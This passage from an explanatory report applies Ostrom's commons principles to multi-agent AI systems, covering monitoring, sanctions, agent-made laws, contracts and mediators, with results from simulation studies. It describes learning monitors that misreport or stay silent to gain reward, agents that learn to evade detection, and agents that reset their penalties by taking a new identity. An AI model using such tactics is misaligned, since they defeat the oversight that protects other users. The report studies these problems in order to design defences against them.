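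But whoever runs the agents may not hold all the records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation can govern all its agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority. Organisations in the second setting could agree in advance that the shared service will log every request and let each of them check the totals.

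Even a complete log of one service can miss use elsewhere. The Ugandan villagers who apparently moved their cutting had to walk further, but an agent may only need to send its requests to a different address. The log may also record an account but not its operator, or the number of requests but not the work each one caused. As with the lake, the designer can look for gaps by comparing recorded use with a separate measurement, such as the server's total load.

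Human review can't keep up with agents that act every second. If 100 agents each make one request a second, they make 8.64 million a day. Even one false alarm per 10,000 requests would produce 864 false alarms a day, which would take 72 hours to review at five minutes each. Reid and colleagues warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Software therefore has to respond first, for example by briefly slowing an agent down, and people can review a sample of cases and any complaints.

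Another learning agent can monitor use fast enough, but it may not report honestly. It may learn to flag innocent agents if it is rewarded for every agent it flags, or to report nothing if it is rewarded when reported overuse is low. A monitor that also uses the resource has a further reason to lie, as the kings in Borah's game did about the stock. Making monitors accountable to users was the feature with the strongest support in Cox and colleagues' review, and it probably matters at least as much when the monitor is a learning agent.

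Audits can make false accusations unprofitable. Suppose a false report earns the monitor 1 unit unless an audit exposes it, and the designer audits one report in ten at random. The expected gain from lying is 0.9 − 0.1 · F, where F is the penalty if an audit exposes the lie, so F must exceed 9 units to make lying unprofitable. Auditing reports doesn't catch a monitor that stays silent about overuse, because there is no report to audit. To test for silence, the designer can have a few agents overharvest small amounts and see whether the monitor reports them.

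## Setting sanctions, and when to make them graduated

Once a monitor can detect overuse, penalties can make it unprofitable. Li and colleagues give the condition for an agent that cares only about its own payoff:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the offence.

If breaking a quota gains an agent 4 units and the monitor detects half of all offences, the fine has to exceed 8. If the monitor detects 90% of them, a fine of 4.5 is enough, so better detection can replace heavier punishment.

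With 50% detection, a flat fine of 9 meets this condition in every round. A graduated fine starts lower. Suppose the fine is 2 for the first detected offence and triples for each later one (6, 18, 54 and so on). The table shows each round's expected fine for two agents. One breaks the quota every time, and the other always keeps to it, but the monitor wrongly flags it 5% of the time.

| Round | Offender's gain | Offender, graduated fine | Offender, flat fine | Honest agent, graduated fine | Honest agent, flat fine |
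|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Total | 24 | 63 | 27 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Under both schedules, a persistent offender loses more than it gains from offending, but an honest agent loses less than a third as much under the graduated one. This matters because monitors make mistakes, and when offences are rare, most of the agents they flag may be innocent.

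However, outcomes vary widely by chance around the average of 63. In about a third of cases, the monitor catches a persistent offender at most twice in six rounds. The offender then pays no more than 8 and comes out at least 16 ahead.

### How offenders can exploit the cheap steps

An offender can also stop before the fines become serious. With 50% detection, the expected fine per offence is 1 at the first level, 3 at the second and 9 at the third, while each offence earns 4. A profit-maximising agent will therefore break the quota until the monitor has caught it twice, and then comply. Over six rounds, it commits an average of 3.75 offences and keeps an average profit of 7.7. The flat fine of 9 would have deterred it from the start.

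Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, is more optimistic, arguing that agents that plan ahead will avoid even lightly punished first offences because they foresee the later penalties. In Harré's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each defection adds a penalty proportional to the number of earlier defections. But a defection also saves a year in prison. If the penalty grows by 0.4 years each time, the penalties for the first three defections are 0, 0.4 and 0.8 years, all less than the year saved. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to defect three times and then stop, unless its record harms it in some other way, as it could if there are false alarms. Under the tripling fines, the next false alarm brings a fine of 18 units for an agent with two detected offences, but only 2 for an agent with a clean record.

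Under graduated fines, an agent that hardly plans ahead may never stop offending. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gains from six rounds of offending have a discounted value of 7.9 units at the start, while the expected fines come to only 6 because the larger fines arrive late. The flat fine still deters this agent because it arrives in the same round as the gain.

An agent can most easily avoid the higher fines in a graduated scheme by returning under a new identity after each offence. It then always faces the first fine, so it expects to pay 1 per offence and keep a net gain of 3. Graduated fines therefore work only on agents that look ahead, can observe their own record and cannot erase it by changing identity.

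But the record should not last forever. False alarms accumulate on it, so from round 28 onwards an honest agent can expect to have paid more in total under the tripling fines than under the flat fine. With hourly checks, round 28 comes after little more than a day. Harré suggests letting penalties fade over time, which would also spare agents that made a real mistake long ago.

Graduated fines can also be too slow for a resource that can collapse. At 50% detection, it takes four rounds on average to detect an agent twice, but five agents each taking 12 tonnes a round empty the lake in three rounds. A designer could make the first fine small while the lake is full and larger than the gain from overfishing when the stock is low. Small first fines are much safer on a server, where an overload does no lasting harm.

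### Talk and penalties among people

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom describes Japanese villages that hired detectives to patrol their shared land. A detective who caught someone breaking the rules could demand cash and sake, and in serious cases the village could ostracize or even banish the offender. Ostrom thought that a heavy fine for someone in unusual difficulty could make that person resentful and less willing to follow the rules later. This reason for starting with small sanctions applies to people and perhaps to the operators of artificial agents, but less clearly to the agents themselves.

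Cox and colleagues' review of field studies found only moderate support for graduated sanctions. Laboratory experiments show the effect of penalties more clearly. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, 1992), groups of eight people shared a common pool, and in some versions they could pay to fine each other. The table shows how much of the possible gain from the pool the groups achieved.

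| | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| Repeated talk only | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, and fines that the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone reduced overuse, but the groups lost more to the fines than they gained from the reduction. People fined each other often, sometimes apparently in revenge for earlier fines. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines rarely needed them, because they had agreed on how much each person could take and almost everyone complied. These groups may also have been more cooperative to begin with, since other groups talked and decided against fines.

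In 2010, Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom reported in *Science* that the same pattern holds when a resource regrows and can run out. People harvested tokens on a shared screen and could pay to penalise each other. They did so, but the penalties did not increase the harvest unless people could also communicate. If people have no shared idea of how much to harvest, someone who loses tokens may not know which behaviour the penalty was for.

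### Trained agents that punish each other

Penalties have a further benefit for agents that learn by trial and error. The loss from overuse comes long after the actions that caused it, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. A penalty that immediately follows overuse is much easier to learn from.

In 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied learning agents that gathered berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it. They did better still when a harmless kind of berry was also taboo. The researchers explain that this arbitrary rule gave agents more practice at punishing, which they had to learn before others could learn to follow the rules. However, the game rewarded agents for punishing offenders correctly, so the study doesn't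 show that they would punish when doing so left them worse off.

Fines also deter less when they arrive late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fine of 9 that arrives 100 steps after the offence counts as only 3.3 when the agent decides whether to offend. To deter an agent that gains 4 from the offence and has a 50% chance of being caught, the late fine would have to be about 22.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues extended the idea in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent systems*, using agents that could see every punishment in the group. Each agent learned to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of, and had a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group.

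Rewarding agents for punishing can also backfire. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that rewards agents for punishing in line with group consensus. In a coin-collecting game, both agents came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

Tang and colleagues proposed a different method, in which each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defection. The penalty grows with the severity of the action. In a public goods game, the network assigned the full penalty to agents that contributed nothing, 79% of it to those that contributed a tenth, 70% to those that contributed a fifth, and none to full contributors.

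This method also tracks whether punishment works. If an agent keeps defecting, the others punish it less often, which is the opposite of the tripling fines. Punishing also reduces the punisher's own reward, and that reward is wasted if the agent doesn't respond.

The test closest to a depletable commons had 12 agents gathering berries. A few of them could take forbidden berries worth 4 points instead of 3, which permanently reduced the value of the ordinary berries to 1. Groups using the method, which reduces punishment when it fails, collected 439 points. When an untrained network decided what counted as defection, they collected 61, so it mattered greatly which actions were punished. Groups that punished every defection without this adjustment also collected 439. The adjustment made a difference only against opponents with fixed behaviour, which agents without it kept punishing in vain.

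The results are consistent with the deterrence condition. In the public goods game, an agent that keeps its token gains 0.4, and four others can punish it, so a penalty of just over 0.1 from each should be enough to deter it. In practice, all agents contributed when the penalty was at least 0.3, regardless of the cost of punishing. At 0.2, all contributed only when that cost was low.

But in this study the method punishes on the agents' behalf and deducts the cost. The study therefore shows that well-aimed punishment can restrain learning agents, but not that self-interested agents will choose to punish. When Tang and colleagues let agents make that choice, most of the standard learning methods failed to learn to use punishment effectively.

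### Language models and costly punishment

Peer punishment has so far done little to increase cooperation among language-model agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports a ten-round public goods game played by groups of four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In one version, an agent could then spend a token to take 3 from another member anonymously. The table shows the average contribution in the last round.

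| Model size (billion parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Punishment lowered contributions slightly at every size. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens.

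Three of the models mostly punished agents that had contributed a lot, which makes contributing less attractive. This can't fully explain why contributions fell, because they fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally. Even the largest model, which targeted low contributors, got no benefit. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

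Teo warns that the finding about whom the models punish varied with the wording and needs to be replicated. The program counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the figures show. All six models belong to one family and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models with up to 70 billion parameters on a game closer to a commons. Ten agents, in two groups of five, share a pool of 100 tokens, and each may take up to 10. The program triples what they leave and divides it equally among all ten. An agent therefore gains 0.7 tokens for each one it takes, while the ten agents' combined total falls by 2.

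In a second version, agents could also spend a token to take 2 tokens from a member of their own group. An agent that takes 10 tokens gains 7, but it would lose 8 if its four group mates each spent one token to punish it. If it then stopped taking tokens, each group mate would earn 3 more in every later round, more than recovering the token they spent after one round.

Kumar and colleagues measured play on a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (purely selfish). After adjusting for differences between models and conditions, play was about 0.05 more selfish with punishment than without it. The difference is small, and the comparison is flawed because the printed instructions for the version with punishment mention eight players instead of ten. Still, there is no sign that the option to punish helped. Agents also could not punish the other group, so restraint in one group might have benefited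 the other.

Capability made more difference than punishment did. In the version without punishment, some small models took nearly all of the 10 tokens allowed, while several larger ones took between 4 and 5. Across all six games in the study, larger models' choices were closer to what was best for the group, and models trained to reason at length were no more selfish than the others.

### An institution that punishes in steps

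Penalties from a central institution have worked better. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), who also studied the shared energy reserve, tested graduated penalties in a simulated market. Pairs of language-model agents ran two firms that could each sell two products. The firms could raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

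The first version of the market had no rules against this. In the second, the instructions forbade it. In the third, a program looked for signs of market division and moved a suspected firm from a warning to a fine and then to suspension. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm could regain its standing by behaving well. In every round, each firm received a notice with its status, the possible penalties and how it could recover.

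Severe market division occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% with the graduated penalties. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. Each version had 90 runs, with pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The notices may be an important part of this success. A language-model agent may not remember last month's fine, so the program keeps the record and repeats it in every round. The firms also did not have to pay to punish each other or decide who deserved it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that the same structure could protect a shared resource, but a shared resource, unlike a market, has a stock that can collapse while the institution is still issuing warnings.

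None of the three versions used a flat fine, so the experiment can't show whether the steps themselves helped. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulated harvest in which language-model agents can punish each other, but a fixed parameter sets the size of the penalty. No study appears to have directly compared graduated and flat penalties on artificial agents that share a resource.

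Such a test would be easy to build into the lake simulation. The two schedules should cost a persistent offender the same, or the test would only compare a heavy penalty with a light one. Over six rounds, a flat fine of 21 costs that offender 63 on average, the same as the tripling fines. The monitor should sometimes fine honest agents by mistake, because the main advantage of starting with small fines is that they do less harm to those agents. An honest agent would expect to pay 6.3 under the flat fine and 0.8 under the tripling fines. Giving only some agents their record each month would show whether graduated fines work without memory.

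### Who pays for punishment

Punishing creates the same dilemma as watching, because each agent would prefer that somebody else did it. On the lake, a fisher who takes an extra tonne gains 0.6 tonnes overall, and each of the others loses 0.4. If a punisher destroys three tonnes of another's catch for each tonne it gives up, it can cancel the offender's gain by giving up 0.2 tonnes. That is worthwhile if it prevents even one later offence, which would take 0.4 tonnes from the punisher. If the punisher loses as much as it destroys, it gives up 0.6 tonnes, which is more than it saves by preventing one offence but less than the honest fishers save as a group.

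Agents can also avoid sanctions altogether by choosing a group without them, as some of the reasoning models did when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them the choice.

One solution is to pay the punisher. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) includes a simulated reward scheme in which an agent makes a net profit of two units by punishing a defector. The Japanese detectives were similarly rewarded with cash and sake. As with paid monitors, the danger is false accusations.

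Retaliation adds to the losses from punishment. In a public goods experiment published in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let people retaliate against their punishers. People then became less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. Teo found almost no sign of retaliation among the Qwen agents, but they did not know who had punished them, so they could only have retaliated against the group as a whole.

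On a shared server, the service can apply the penalties itself, so individual users don't bear the burden of punishing others or face retaliation for it. All users, including those who would never have volunteered to punish, then pay for enforcement through the price of the service.

### When an agent does not respond to fines

A fine works only if the agent adjusts its behaviour to what it earns, and many artificial agents don't. A trained agent whose network no longer changes will act the same way after a hundred fines, and a language-model agent may never learn that it was fined. There are three other ways to respond.

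| Response | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine the agent | What the agent earns from overuse | The agent ignores its earnings or doesn't know its record |
| Retrain the agent | How the agent behaves in future | Nobody who can change the agent is willing to, or it learns to avoid detection |
| Restrict its access | What the agent is able to take | It can return under another name, or the monitor has flagged the wrong agent |
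| Penalise the operator | What the operator earns by running the agent | Nobody can trace the agent, or the operator can't control it |

Retraining turns the penalty into a learning signal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests penalising the steps that led up to an offence as well as the offence itself, so that the agent learns to avoid the whole sequence. But an agent can also reduce its expected fine by becoming harder to catch. With a gain of 4 and a fine of 9, lowering the chance of detection from 50% to 40% cuts the expected fine from 4.5 to 3.6, which is less than the gain from overuse. The designer should therefore check the retrained agent's resource use with a method that was not part of the training.

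Restricting an agent's access works even if the agent doesn't understand the sanction. Steven Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, calls this containment, as opposed to deterrence. Johnson proposes graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, starting with warnings, followed by slower access, suspended privileges and finally a ban. Agents and their operators can look up their status at any time. The early steps threaten agents that remember them with harsher sanctions, while slower access limits the damage even from agents that don't remember.

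Johnson also treats a broken agent differently from a dishonest one. If an agent's errors look random, the system quarantines it without adding to its record, which gives the operator time to repair it. If the repair takes too long, the normal penalties begin. Johnson simulated other parts of the proposal, but the simulation never triggered the sanctions, so this part is untested.

Sanctions on the lake have to contain overfishing early. If one agent catches 20 tonnes a month while the other four catch 10 each, the lake is empty in the third month. If that agent receives a warning after the first offence, a fine after the second and a suspension after the third, the suspension comes when there are no fish left.

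Even a suspension after the first offence would not repair the damage, because the stock has regrown to only 80 tonnes by then. If the other four keep catching 10 tonnes each, the stock stays at 80, then starts to fall again once the offender returns to its old quota of 10 tonnes. To refill the lake during the suspension, the four would have to catch 10 tonnes less in total for one month. The offender overcaught by the same amount, so a fine of that value could compensate them. The designer should set this repayment separately from any penalty meant to deter, because an offender that only has to repay its excess catch when caught still gains whenever the monitor misses it.

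Operators meet the requirements for graduated fines even when their agents don't, because a company remembers its fines, plans ahead and is harder to rename than an agent. Johnson proposes notifying the operator at the higher sanction levels, so that it can pause the agent and fix the fault. If all of an operator's agents share one record, the operator can no longer reset the fine by starting a new agent.

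When an operator's agents share one record, however, the fine should depend on how often they offend relative to their number or their total use, with an allowance for the monitor's known error rate. Otherwise, false alarms can lead to large fines for an operator with many honest agents. For example, if an operator runs ten honest agents, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per round, and every alarm triples the next fine, it expects to pay about 300 units over six rounds. With separate records, it would expect to pay less than 8 in total.

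## Letting agents make rules and agreements themselves

Under Ostrom's third design principle, most of the people bound by a rule can help change it. Her reason was that people who use a resource every day notice when a rule does not fit and can adjust it. She did not expect participation to guarantee obedience, since keeping a rule is much harder than agreeing to it when people can gain by breaking it.

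Software agents may follow a rule whether or not they agreed to it. If the program caps an agent's catch at 10 tonnes, the agent can't take more, even if it didn't vote for the cap. Letting agents make the rules is therefore worthwhile mainly if they write better rules than the designer would, or revise them sooner.

### Laws written as code

Rehm tested this with GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim lake in which five copies of a model write their own laws. Each agent needs 7 tonnes of fish a round for up to twelve rounds. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when they run out, it starves and leaves the game.

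After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the lake and reports any errors to the agent that proposed it, which gets two chances to fix them. The other agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. If a majority votes for the law, it runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

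Rehm used three lakes and eight models, with five runs per model. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. (An agent that the others vote out does not count as starved.)

| Lake | Steady catch it can supply (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 100 tonnes throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinks to 65 tonnes | 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
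| Shrinks to 56 tonnes | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The evidence for the apparently large gain on the plentiful lake is weak. The comparison has a p-value of .035 on its own, but Rehm ran six such comparisons, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. After correction for this, the p-value is .211, so chance could explain the gain.

The effect also varied between models. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded without laws and succeeded in four of five runs with them, which accounts for nearly half of the overall gain. Groups of Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one. The laws also did not clearly reduce overuse. Across all models, groups caught more than half the lake's capacity in about a fifth of rounds, with or without laws.

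On the smallest lake, 28 tonnes a round is exactly enough for four agents, so the group can survive if it removes one member early or finds another source of food. Rehm gave some groups a treasury of 100 units at the start, which more than covers the shortfall of 7 tonnes a round for twelve rounds, but the agents had to pass a law to hand it out. Other groups had no treasury but used extended reasoning. Each change raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs).

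The two remedies succeeded equally often, but more agents survived with a treasury. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five. Across all runs, 56 of the 200 agents with a treasury were alive at the end, compared with 33 of the 200 with extended reasoning. The better remedy depended on the model. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash with a treasury kept everyone alive in every run, but with extended reasoning they lasted only 2.8 rounds on average. GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded in three of five runs with extended reasoning and in none with a treasury.

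Reasoning helped in this game, although it has been associated with less cooperation in some public goods games. One possible reason is that agents here can turn a good analysis into a rule that binds everyone.

### Why laws that could have saved the group failed

Agents often proposed removing members but almost never voted to remove them. The table covers 2,171 proposals from all three lakes, in runs without extended reasoning or a starting treasury.

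| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Sharing of fish or savings | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Voters were sometimes right to reject proposals to remove agents. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents to remove would have removed two or more at once, although a full lake of that size can feed four.

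To find out what made the difference, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and varied when it removed an agent. The ballot named the victim if the removal was immediate, but its list of effects left out a removal due in a later round. Agents voted for the immediate removal on 8% of ballots and for the deferred one on 55%.

Most of the agents noticed what the deferred law would do. The summary mentioned the removal, and two thirds of the voters who read the summary described it in their explanations. When voters saw the full code instead, an even larger share described the removal, yet 35% approved it when it was deferred, compared with 4% when it was immediate.

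The timing of a removal affected votes more than whether the ballot named the agent to be removed. In a follow-up, immediate removals won 15% of votes when the ballot did not name the agent, not much more than the 9% they won when it did. For deferred removals, approval fell by 38.6 percentage points when the ballot named the voter and by 5.5 when it named another agent.

Deferring a removal helps it pass but may not save the group. Across all of Rehm's experiments, agents enacted 66 deferred removal laws, and in only 24 of these cases did the group later remove anyone. Delay may also be costly. On the smallest lake, all seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until at least the seventh. (The groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.)

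Most groups also failed when one agent could enact laws without a vote. Their success rate was 15%, which is not reliably better than the 2.5% under majority rule. These single rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups did.

The agents' willingness to leave depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. On a lake that could not feed everyone, agents approved their own removal on 34% of ballots. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. A designer who lets agents vote on such questions therefore influences the result by how they write the instructions.

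Summaries can also mislead voters. One law that passed on the smallest lake was described as a "fair lottery", but its code chose whom to keep by how long they had been in the game. It removed four of the five agents, including its author. A designer should test each law on the present lake and several possible future ones, and show voters the results. This would reveal deferred removals, though Rehm's findings suggest that fewer such measures would then pass. If the group may need an emergency measure, the designer should decide on it, or build up a reserve, before supplies run short.

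### Elected leaders and shared norms

Agents can also elect someone to propose a plan instead of voting on each law. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested this on a variant of GovSim with up to six rounds and a random regrowth rate for the fish. In groups of eight, four agents stood as candidates, with instructions that gave them characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. In each round the candidates wrote plans and the other four agents voted. The winning plan guided the harvest, but every agent still chose its own catch.

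Across all the models and settings tested, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total and survived 129% longer than groups without leaders. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived | Runs that lasted six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
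| Appointed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Appointed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A good appointed leader did better than elected ones and shared the catch more equally. Elections mainly protected groups from bad leaders, because agents rarely voted for competitive candidates. Elections are therefore most useful when the designer can't tell in advance which agent would lead well. Elected leaders had a clearer advantage in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, which caught an average total of 161 under elected leaders and 131 under appointed ones.

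However, the comparison with leaderless groups does not isolate the effect of elections. Groups with elections included four candidates with special personalities, while leaderless groups had none. Some of these candidates caught very little, which may partly explain why the fish lasted longer. A better test would keep the same candidates but pick the winning plan at random.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* removed leaders and had every agent propose a norm in plain language each round. The group then voted, and the program announced the winner to everyone. Agents could see how others were doing and imitate the successful ones. Agents did not know the formula linking their effort to the future stock. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

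Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could imitate but not vote and 16.2 for groups that could do neither. Imitation can spread overuse because an agent that takes too many fish looks successful until the stock falls.

Voting helped some models more than others. GPT-4o groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models in this comparison averaged 32.3. In the main experiment, on a fast-growing stock, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit. They kept adjusting their norm, changing the target effort quickly at first and later raising it cautiously. GPT-4o groups left their target almost unchanged and typically lasted about 30 rounds. This fits Ostrom's reason for letting users help change the rules, since groups benefit from that ability only if they use it.

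None of these three studies shows that agents benefit from making a rule themselves rather than just from having one. A researcher could test this by letting one group write its own rules and imposing the same rules on another group. Janssen and colleagues made a similar comparison with people and found that private plots worked about as well when they were imposed as when participants chose them.

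### Binding contracts and mediators

Unlike a law, which a majority can impose on members that voted against it, a contract binds only the agents that accept it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adapted contracts from economics for reinforcement-learning agents. One agent proposes that certain actions will trigger payments between the agents, and any other agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the payments happen automatically when an agent takes those actions. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what they earn.

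Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector pays the other player 1.5 units. The same payment works for Ostrom's two herders. The table shows what one herder earns.

| | Other holds back | Other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no contract | 10 | −1 |
| Overgraze, no contract | 11 | 0 |
| Hold back, with contract | 10 | 0.5 |
| Overgraze, with contract | 9.5 | 0 |

If both overgraze, their payments cancel out. With the contract, holding back is better whatever the other herder does, and any payment above 1 unit would be enough to make it so. Both have a reason to sign because they expect to earn 10 each with the contract and nothing without it. Unlike the peer punishments in many experiments, the payment destroys nothing, since one herder receives what the other pays.

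On the lake with five fishers, an agent that takes an extra tonne gains 0.6 tonnes overall, while the other four lose 1.6 tonnes between them. A contract could require the agent to compensate them for this loss in full, which would leave it one tonne worse off for taking the extra tonne.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the best possible outcome for the group as a whole. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. The proof assumes that all agents can observe the full state of the game and that only one of them proposes contracts. If several can propose, an agent may try to improve its bargaining position in ways that leave the group worse off.

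The best total may still be split very unfairly. One herder could offer the contract and demand 10 units from the other for signing it. The other would earn 10 from the meadow and hand it all over, which is no worse than the zero it would earn without a contract. The proposer would end up with 20. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the payments, though this may reduce the total.

They also tested contracts in the apple game, with two, four or eight agents. An agent that took an apple with fewer than four others nearby had to pay the rest of the group. The agents chose only the size of the payment, since the researchers had decided which apples to protect. Ordinary training did not work well because the agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned how to behave under good ones. The researchers first trained them under random contracts, then let them learn which to propose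 and accept. With four and eight agents, this led to higher total rewards than selfish training. Two agents did better without contracts, since the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

A mediator can achieve cooperation without payments. Suppose each of two herders may delegate the grazing decision to a program whose plan both can read. If both delegate, the program limits grazing for both. If only one does, it overgrazes for that herder. When the other herder delegates, delegating earns 10 and refusing earns at most 0. When the other refuses and overgrazes, delegating earns 0, the same as overgrazing without the program.

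This plan could destroy the lake's fish stock, because if one of five fishers refused to delegate, the mediator would respond by overfishing on behalf of the other four. A mediator for a resource that can collapse needs a milder response, such as excluding the agent that refused.

### Which mechanisms work best across models

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation in the four games of CoopEval, and contracts worked best. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator of its own design, and all the agents voted for any proposals they approved of. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

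As before, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The first column of scores averages all six models tested (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two). The second comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |
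| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Switching drives out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when there is no mechanism, because others exploit them. A contract, a mediator or repeated games make switching favour models that cooperate. This matters for a shared service because its users will probably replace an agent that keeps losing.

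Contracts did better than mediators at first mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate. One well-designed contract was often enough for the whole group. Some models gained more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

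The low scores for reputation contrast with the large effect that Ren and colleagues found, but they instructed their agents to consider how others saw them. In CoopEval, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Giving models more information about the past reduced cooperation further.

CoopEval's ranking may not apply to a shared lake. Its games have only two or three players and no resource stock, and the program records every action and enforces every agreement. On a lake, a contract that charges for overfishing depends on somebody measuring each catch correctly. Tewolde and colleagues also note that universal defection remains a stable outcome under all these mechanisms, so a group can fail even when a good agreement is available.

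### When the rules do not cover the situation

Mechanism design is the theory of writing rules under which self-interested behaviour serves the group. But a contract can only respond to situations that its writers anticipated and the program can measure. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that if contracts can't distinguish all the relevant situations, some loss remains whatever common mechanism the group uses. Agents that care about others' welfare as well as their own can reduce this loss.

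The lake shows how this can happen. Suppose the fish left after the harvest normally double, but in some months a disease limits their growth to half. The agents can see that the fish are sick, but the program that enforces the contract can't detect it. The group can catch 50 tonnes from a full lake in a healthy month, but only 33 in a sick month, if the stock is to recover. A fixed limit of 50 shrinks the stock whenever the fish are sick, and a limit of 33 wastes 17 tonnes whenever they are healthy. If the loss from each extra tonne falls mostly on others, selfish agents will take the full limit whether or not the fish are sick. Agents that care about the group can work under the higher limit and catch less when they see sick fish.

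The argument depends on the contract treating situations the same when they call for different behaviour. If the program had a sensor for the disease, the group could write two limits, and the gap would close. So the theorem doesn't contradict the one by Christoffersen and colleagues, who assume that a contract can depend on everything that matters. The caring agents must also recognise the situation and judge correctly what would help. If they mistook sick fish for healthy ones, they would fail to save the lake despite their good intentions.

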